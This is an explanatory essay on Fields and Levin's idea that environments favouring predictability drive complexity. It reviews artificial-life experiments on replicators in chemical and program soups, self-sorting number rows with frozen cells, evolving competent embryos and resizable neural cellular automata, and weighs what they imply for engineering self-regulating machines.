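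Pigozzi and Levin measured causal emergence, the information that a whole system carries about its next state beyond what its parts carry:

Φʳ = I(X_t, X_{t+1}) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ_t, X_{t+1})

Here X_t is the composition at time t, Xᵢ_t is the amount of molecule type i, and I is mutual information, or how much can be learned about one quantity from another. They approximated this by dividing the system into two parts. Φʳ was positively correlated with self-replication in 73 of 100 runs, and 54 of these correlations were statistically significant. A neural network given the first quarter of a run's Φʳ values predicted later replication better than networks given other measurements of the soup.

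They then intervened after each split, trying every possible addition or removal of a molecule and making the change that raised Φʳ most. In a separate set of runs, they made the change that lowered it most.

| Treatment | Persistence of replicators (steps) | Share of time spent replicating |
|---|---|---|
| Φʳ raised | 874 | 88% |
| No intervention | 716 | 88% |
| Φʳ lowered | 559 | 80% |

Raising Φʳ made replicators last longer but barely changed how soon the first one appeared. Since clusters were already replicating 88% of the time without intervention, the experiment gives better evidence about what sustains replication than about what starts it.

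It also does not test whether environments engineer complexity, since the surroundings in GARD supply molecules at random and the researchers chose the interventions. Φʳ also does not measure how easily an environment could predict a cluster. For instance, the block of 100 bound parts would be easy to predict but have a low Φʳ, because any one part carries the same information as the whole.

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, used computer programs instead of molecules. They started with a soup of 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a very simple programming language. In each round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran the combined code, which could overwrite either program, and then separated them. Although the researchers did not reward any behaviour, self-replicating programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000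 runs.

Luck in the starting mixture cannot explain why replicators take over, because only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds. Replicators still took over in about half the runs without random mutation and with a fixed pattern of pairings, so mutation was not necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

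Whether replicators appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They also designed a variant of SUBLEQ in which a 25-byte replicator was possible, but none arose there either. These results are the best support here for the claim that life is probable given suitable conditions, but they also show how much depends on the conditions. The corresponding unknown for the early Earth is how simple a molecular replicator can be.

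After replicators take over the soup, each program is surrounded by near-copies of itself, which makes its environment more predictable, as Fields and Levin would expect. But replicators spread by overwriting their neighbours, and no program benefits from being able to predict the others.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave the environment a larger role in the follow-up, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs among 32 niches and assigned each niche a polynomial to calculate. Programs that gave correct answers had up to a 100% chance of interacting with others, less a penalty for long running times, while programs that failed had a 30% chance. Programs still had to evolve a way to copy themselves.

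The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, leaving no room for calculation. Later ones used a built-in block-copy instruction that needed only a few bytes. The tasks sped up this change but weren't necessary for it. When the researchers removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, programs evolved a more complicated copying loop. This loop consistently took over when there were tasks, but without them it still hadn't fully taken over after ten million rounds.

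Here the environment influences how replicators are built, and it loosely favours programs that behave as "expected". But the researchers chose the polynomials, and nothing in the environment predicts what a program will do or learns from wrong predictions. Ordinary selection for correct answers accounts for the result. To test Fields and Levin's mechanism directly, researchers could add a learning system that predicts each program's behaviour, and let the programs it predicts most accurately interact more often. If Fields and Levin are right, larger and more layered programs should evolve, although programs that do nothing would be the easiest to predict.

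## What it suggests for building artificial systems

Fields and Levin suggest that human engineers act like a generic "environment" when they design artificial living systems. Engineers are part of a machine's environment by definition. The more interesting claim is that they affect the machine the way surroundings supposedly affect an organism.

The comparison fits engineers better than it fits ponds. An engineer tests prototypes and discards the ones that misbehave, whereas it is hard to see why a pond would favour predictable tadpoles. The inert-lump objection also doesn't apply to engineers, because they would reject a robot that did nothing, however predictable it was. Unlike a generic environment, though, engineers have a target before the system exists, so their success is weak evidence about what unplanned surroundings do.

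The comparison also suggests that a designer could work like an environment, which affects a system only through its boundary, rather than like a clockmaker, who specifies every gear. The designer would start with parts that already regulate themselves and supply the conditions and constraints under which they assemble. This design rule is an inference from Fields and Levin's comparison, but Levin argues for something close to it in separate work with the biologist Jamie Davies. According to SynBioBeta's *A Different Biology*, Davies and Levin think that bioengineering with "agential" materials, meaning cells and tissues that solve problems themselves, could transform regenerative medicine and robotics.

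In their 2022 companion paper, Fields and colleagues give a scientific reason to build biobots, which are small artificial bodies made of living cells, often with unaltered genes. Evolution on Earth has run only once, so biobots would provide further cases for testing general laws about how bodies organise themselves.

### Goals, damage and novelty

A system is goal-seeking if it returns to a set state after something moves it away. The FEP describes every persistent system this way, so the argument supports this property best. But the FEP doesn't specify which state the system returns to. A robot that always returns to the same ditch is as predictable as one that always returns to its charger, so the engineer still has to supply the goal.

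Robustness means reaching a target state even when some of the parts needed to reach it are damaged. A thermostat can compensate for an open window but not for a broken sensor, so it is goal-directed but not very robust. Fields and Levin's argument supports robustness only where repair keeps a system more predictable than making it harder to damage would.

Open-endedness is the capacity to keep producing new kinds of structure or behaviour. The argument gives no direct reason to expect it, and an environment that favours predictability might well suppress it.

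### Sorting numbers with broken parts

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, tested robustness in a very simple system. They treated a row of 100 numbers as a body. Each number is a cell, and ascending order is the target morphology, like the order of organs from head to tail. Sorting programs usually have a central controller that inspects the row and moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each cell its own rule and ran all the cells in parallel. They adapted three standard methods:

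- **Bubble sort:** a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own number is smaller, or with its right neighbour if its own number is larger.
- **Insertion sort:** a cell waits until all the cells to its left are in order, then moves left past any larger neighbour.
- **Selection sort:** a cell aims for the leftmost position and swaps with the cell there if its own number is smaller. Otherwise it aims one place further right.

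They then "froze" some cells so that these could not start a move. In some runs other cells could still push the frozen ones aside, and in others nothing could move them. The error score is the number of cells that are smaller than the cell on their left. These are averages over 100 runs:

| Rule and fault | 1 frozen cell | 2 frozen cells | 3 frozen cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble, movable | 0 | 0.80 | 2.64 |
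| Selection, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection, immovable | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

The self-sorting versions made fewer errors than the centrally controlled ones under both kinds of fault. Bubble sort did best when other cells could move the frozen ones, and selection sort did best when they could not, so an engineer choosing a rule has to know which faults to expect.

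The error score also understates the difference between the rules. In bubble sort, cells only swap with their neighbours, so they cannot get past an immovable frozen cell. The two sides sort separately, which leaves at most two errors, one on each side of the frozen cell, even if dozens of numbers are stuck on the wrong side. In selection sort, cells can jump over the frozen cell, and the single error is usually that cell being in the wrong place.

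Zhang and colleagues also found that a row sometimes became less sorted before it became more sorted. They call this "delayed gratification" and measure it as the later gain minus the earlier loss, divided by that loss. For self-sorting bubble sort, the average rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. They conclude that the row backtracks in response to obstacles and not merely at random, although selection sort showed no clear trend. They acknowledge that no cell checks whether its move has improved the row. The row is goal-seeking in the minimal sense that it tends to reach one state despite obstacles.

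When the researchers mixed cells that followed different rules, the rows still sorted themselves completely. When one type of cell sorted upwards and the other downwards, the rows started about 50% sorted and stalled at 42.5%, 73.7% or 38.3%, depending on the combination. So a designer can let the parts use different methods, as long as they share the same goal.

In the mixed rows, cells with the same rule also tended to cluster partway through the sorting, although nobody had programmed them to and no cell could detect another's rule. In the mixture of bubble and selection sort, this clustering peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where both types used the same rule. Zhang and colleagues think differences in speed may explain it. A designer who lets the parts control themselves may therefore be able to predict the result but be less able to predict how the system reaches it.

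The sorting experiment supports a narrower idea than the FEP, which is that local control can tolerate faults. It doesn't depend on the FEP, since it has no environment that predicts the row and the researchers wrote every rule. The comparison with centrally controlled programs was also weak, because standard sorting methods assume that every move succeeds. A harder test would use a central controller that could detect frozen cells and work around them.

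### Embryos that hide their flaws

Shreesha and Levin (2023) added natural selection in *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model*. Their simulated embryos are rows of 50 cells, each with a gene that gives it a number from 1 to 50. An embryo's fitness depends on how close its numbers are to ascending order, with 1.0 for perfect order and 0.5 for random order. In each generation, the fittest 10% survive, exchange sections of their rows to produce offspring, and undergo mutations.

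"Hardwired" embryos keep the cell order they inherit. "Competent" embryos can make a limited number of swaps between neighbouring cells before selection, a simple form of regulative development, but their offspring inherit the uncorrected order.

Hardwired populations took 250 generations to produce a perfectly ordered individual. Populations allowed 20 swaps took 93 generations, those allowed 100 took 37, and those allowed 400 took 5. In mixed populations, competent embryos with just 10 swaps took over when they made up 30% of the starting population, but at 2.5% they failed even with 95 swaps.

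In another experiment, Shreesha and Levin let the number of swaps evolve, and it rose from between 1 and 15 to about 470. Meanwhile, the genes stopped improving, and the inherited order settled at a fitness of 0.52, barely better than random. Within about 20 generations, an embryo's final fitness no longer correlated with the quality of its genes. Selection acts on the finished body, so it does not favor good genes over bad genes that the cells have corrected. Shreesha and Levin think this could explain why planarian flatworms have such reliable bodies despite their disordered genomes.

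The same thing could happen to an engineer who only tests finished products. If a robot's parts compensate for each other's faults, it may pass every test while flaws accumulate in its design, then fail suddenly when the parts can no longer compensate. A sensible precaution, inferred from Shreesha and Levin's results, would be to also test the robot with self-correction switched off, much as they scored the embryos' inherited order separately.

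Of the simulations discussed here, this one comes closest to Fields and Levin's claim, because its fitness rule acts as an environment that rewards one reliable outcome, which favours parts that can regulate themselves. But it doesn't use the FEP, and the researchers gave the cells both their ability to move and a target order. The embryos also stay at 50 cells in a row and gain no new levels of organisation, so the simulation doesn't test the claim about growing complexity.

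### Power and data

The result also depended on self-correction carrying no fitness penalty. When Shreesha and Levin subtracted 0.0001 from an embryo's fitness for each swap it was allowed (0.047 for 470 swaps), the genes kept improving over 3,000 generations and the number of swaps fell. Nobody has measured the equivalent penalty in real embryos. Zhang and colleagues measured the work of sorting differently, by counting comparisons between cells as well as swaps. By this count, self-sorting took fewer steps than central control for bubble and insertion sort, but more for selection sort.

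Programmers have to make simulated cells use up an artificial energy supply, because the computer's electricity arrives whatever the cells do. Fields and colleagues consider this strict separation of power from data a critical difference between present-day computers and organisms. An organism has to use what it senses to keep itself supplied with energy.

Fields and Levin also distinguish an artificial neural network from the hardware that runs it. As a mathematical function, a node turns a set of numbers into another number, so it has no shape and uses no energy. Once built, it has a physical layout and needs power, and whether it lasts depends on how it regulates its exchange of energy.

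This suggests making a robot partly responsible for its own energy supply. A solar-powered robot could use light both for power and as a clue to the weather, so better predictions would directly help it keep running. Its goal of staying charged would then come partly from its own needs and less from an instruction. But there are good reasons to keep power and data separate. A computer with a steady power supply keeps working when its sensors are wrong, while a solar robot that misreads the light could lose the energy it needs to correct the mistake. Combining power and data could therefore strengthen goal-seeking but weaken robustness. Fields and colleagues do not test these inferences.

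Fields and Levin's own recommendations are more modest. They favour building a network's connection strengths into its hardware so that they don't have to be fetched from memory, and suggest surveillance drones as one use. They also think that a body's changeable shape is a useful computing resource, even if a designer only simulates it. Levin and Giovanni Pezzulo return to the comparison between organisms and machines in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), listed among the Levin Lab's publications, whose subtitle refers to a "biological route from chemistry to cognition and creativity".

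### Changing the target

If the parts regulate themselves, a designer also needs a way to change what they build. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, looked for one in neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all use the same small neural network. At each step, the network uses a cell's state and those of its eight neighbours to calculate how the cell's state should change. The researchers trained the network until a single starting cell could grow into a chosen emoji on a grid of 67 × 67 cells.

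The network has 12,416 adjustable numbers, and uncoordinated changes to them usually ruin the result. Hartl and colleagues left these numbers as they were and added small, coordinated corrections, using a method called low-rank adaptation that is common in adjusting large language models. For each layer of the network, they used:

W′ = W + β₀[ln(d_x) A_xB_x + ln(d_y) A_yB_y]

W is the layer's original table of connection weights and W′ is the corrected one. The desired width and height are d_x and d_y times the originals, so d_x = 2 means twice as wide. Each A is a column of learned numbers and each B is a row, and their product is a table the same size as W. β₀ is a constant. If d_x and d_y are both 1, the logarithms are zero and nothing changes. Doubling and halving the width produce equal and opposite corrections.

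A correction for one direction needs 320 numbers, 2.6% of the network's total. The researchers trained the corrections on a fish emoji at 25 combinations of width and height, between 25 and 49 pixels. The same corrections worked without further training for sizes outside this range and for other emojis, including a lizard and a fire extinguisher. All of these networks had the same base, which the researchers had trained on 120 emojis together. They do not expect the corrections to transfer between networks trained separately, because such networks can do the same job with their weights arranged differently.

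This is good evidence that a designer can change a whole form without specifying what each cell does. It doesn't involve the FEP, because the researchers trained the network by comparing its output with a target picture. They also looked for a similar correction that would enable automata to regenerate when they otherwise couldn't, but found none that worked generally. Growing into a form and repairing it are evidently separate abilities, and there may be a simple way to adjust one but not the other.

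Evolution may sometimes supply the larger target. *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* describes simulated cells that at first regulated only their own internal condition. Their networks evolved until the cells could also build the bands of a French flag, a standard test of pattern formation.

### Can a predictable system keep surprising?

Once a system has sorted a row of numbers, perfectly ordered an embryo or finished an emoji, it produces nothing new. This is acceptable in a medical implant, which should do the same thing every time. But such a system falls short of the broader aim of artificial life, which *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes as understanding "life as it could be".

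An environment that favours predictability seems likely to produce such systems. If the environment assigns a familiar behaviour a probability of 99%, the surprisal of that behaviour is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A new behaviour with a probability of 1% initially has a surprisal of about 4.6 nats, even if it later turns out to be useful and regular.

Variation, inheritance and selection alone have not kept digital evolution from stalling. Open-ended evolution appears to need organisms that reproduce reliably, in a medium that allows a practically unlimited variety of bodies and interactions. Parents must be able to have offspring more complex than themselves, and mutations must lead from one viable body to others. Something must also keep driving change once the population is doing well.

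Regulative development could make reproduction more reliable, since an embryo that corrects mistakes is more likely to survive. It could also keep mutants alive long enough for further mutations to accumulate. But if the mutants' cells always rebuild the same body, these mutations produce nothing new. Planarians may be an example. Shreesha and Levin point out that no one has reported a genetic strain of planarian with an abnormal body, although such strains are common in flies and mice. They find it unclear how new planarian species arise.

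Fields and Levin's argument describes a pressure towards complexity, which could produce more complex offspring. However, this pressure should weaken as the environment's predictions improve. The argument also assumes a medium in which larger bodies are possible. Their 2020 paper leaves some room for variety, since it describes evolution as a search across a rugged landscape with multiple attractors, or stable outcomes. A lineage could move from one attractor to another, but if the set of attractors is fixed and finite, it will eventually run out of new ones.

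One way to keep the process going is to let the environment change too, as in Fields and colleagues' comparison with adversarial networks. If organisms evolve alongside each other, a change in one gives the others something new to predict. This could drive evolution for a long time, although organisms that only reduce surprise might also settle into a shared routine. An engineer could disturb that routine by introducing new tasks or new kinds of parts.

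The scale at which the engineer wants predictability also matters. Someone may want a rescue robot to reach an injured person reliably without caring how it crosses the rubble. Its methods can then vary widely while its results stay predictable, just as Zhang and colleagues' rows reached the same order by different routes. Predictability at this scale allows the robot to find new ways of reaching its goal, but not to adopt new goals.

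A more thorough solution is to reward improvement in prediction instead of predictability. If an observer's average surprise at a system falls from 5 nats to 1 as the observer learns how it behaves, the system earns a reward of 4. Surprise at a brick starts low and surprise at random noise stays high, so neither earns anything. Once the observer has learned the system's habits, the system must do something new to earn more. An engineer could build this rule into a simulation, and it would deal with the inert lump as well. But it replaces Fields and Levin's criterion, and they would have to explain why it would hold in an environment without an engineer.
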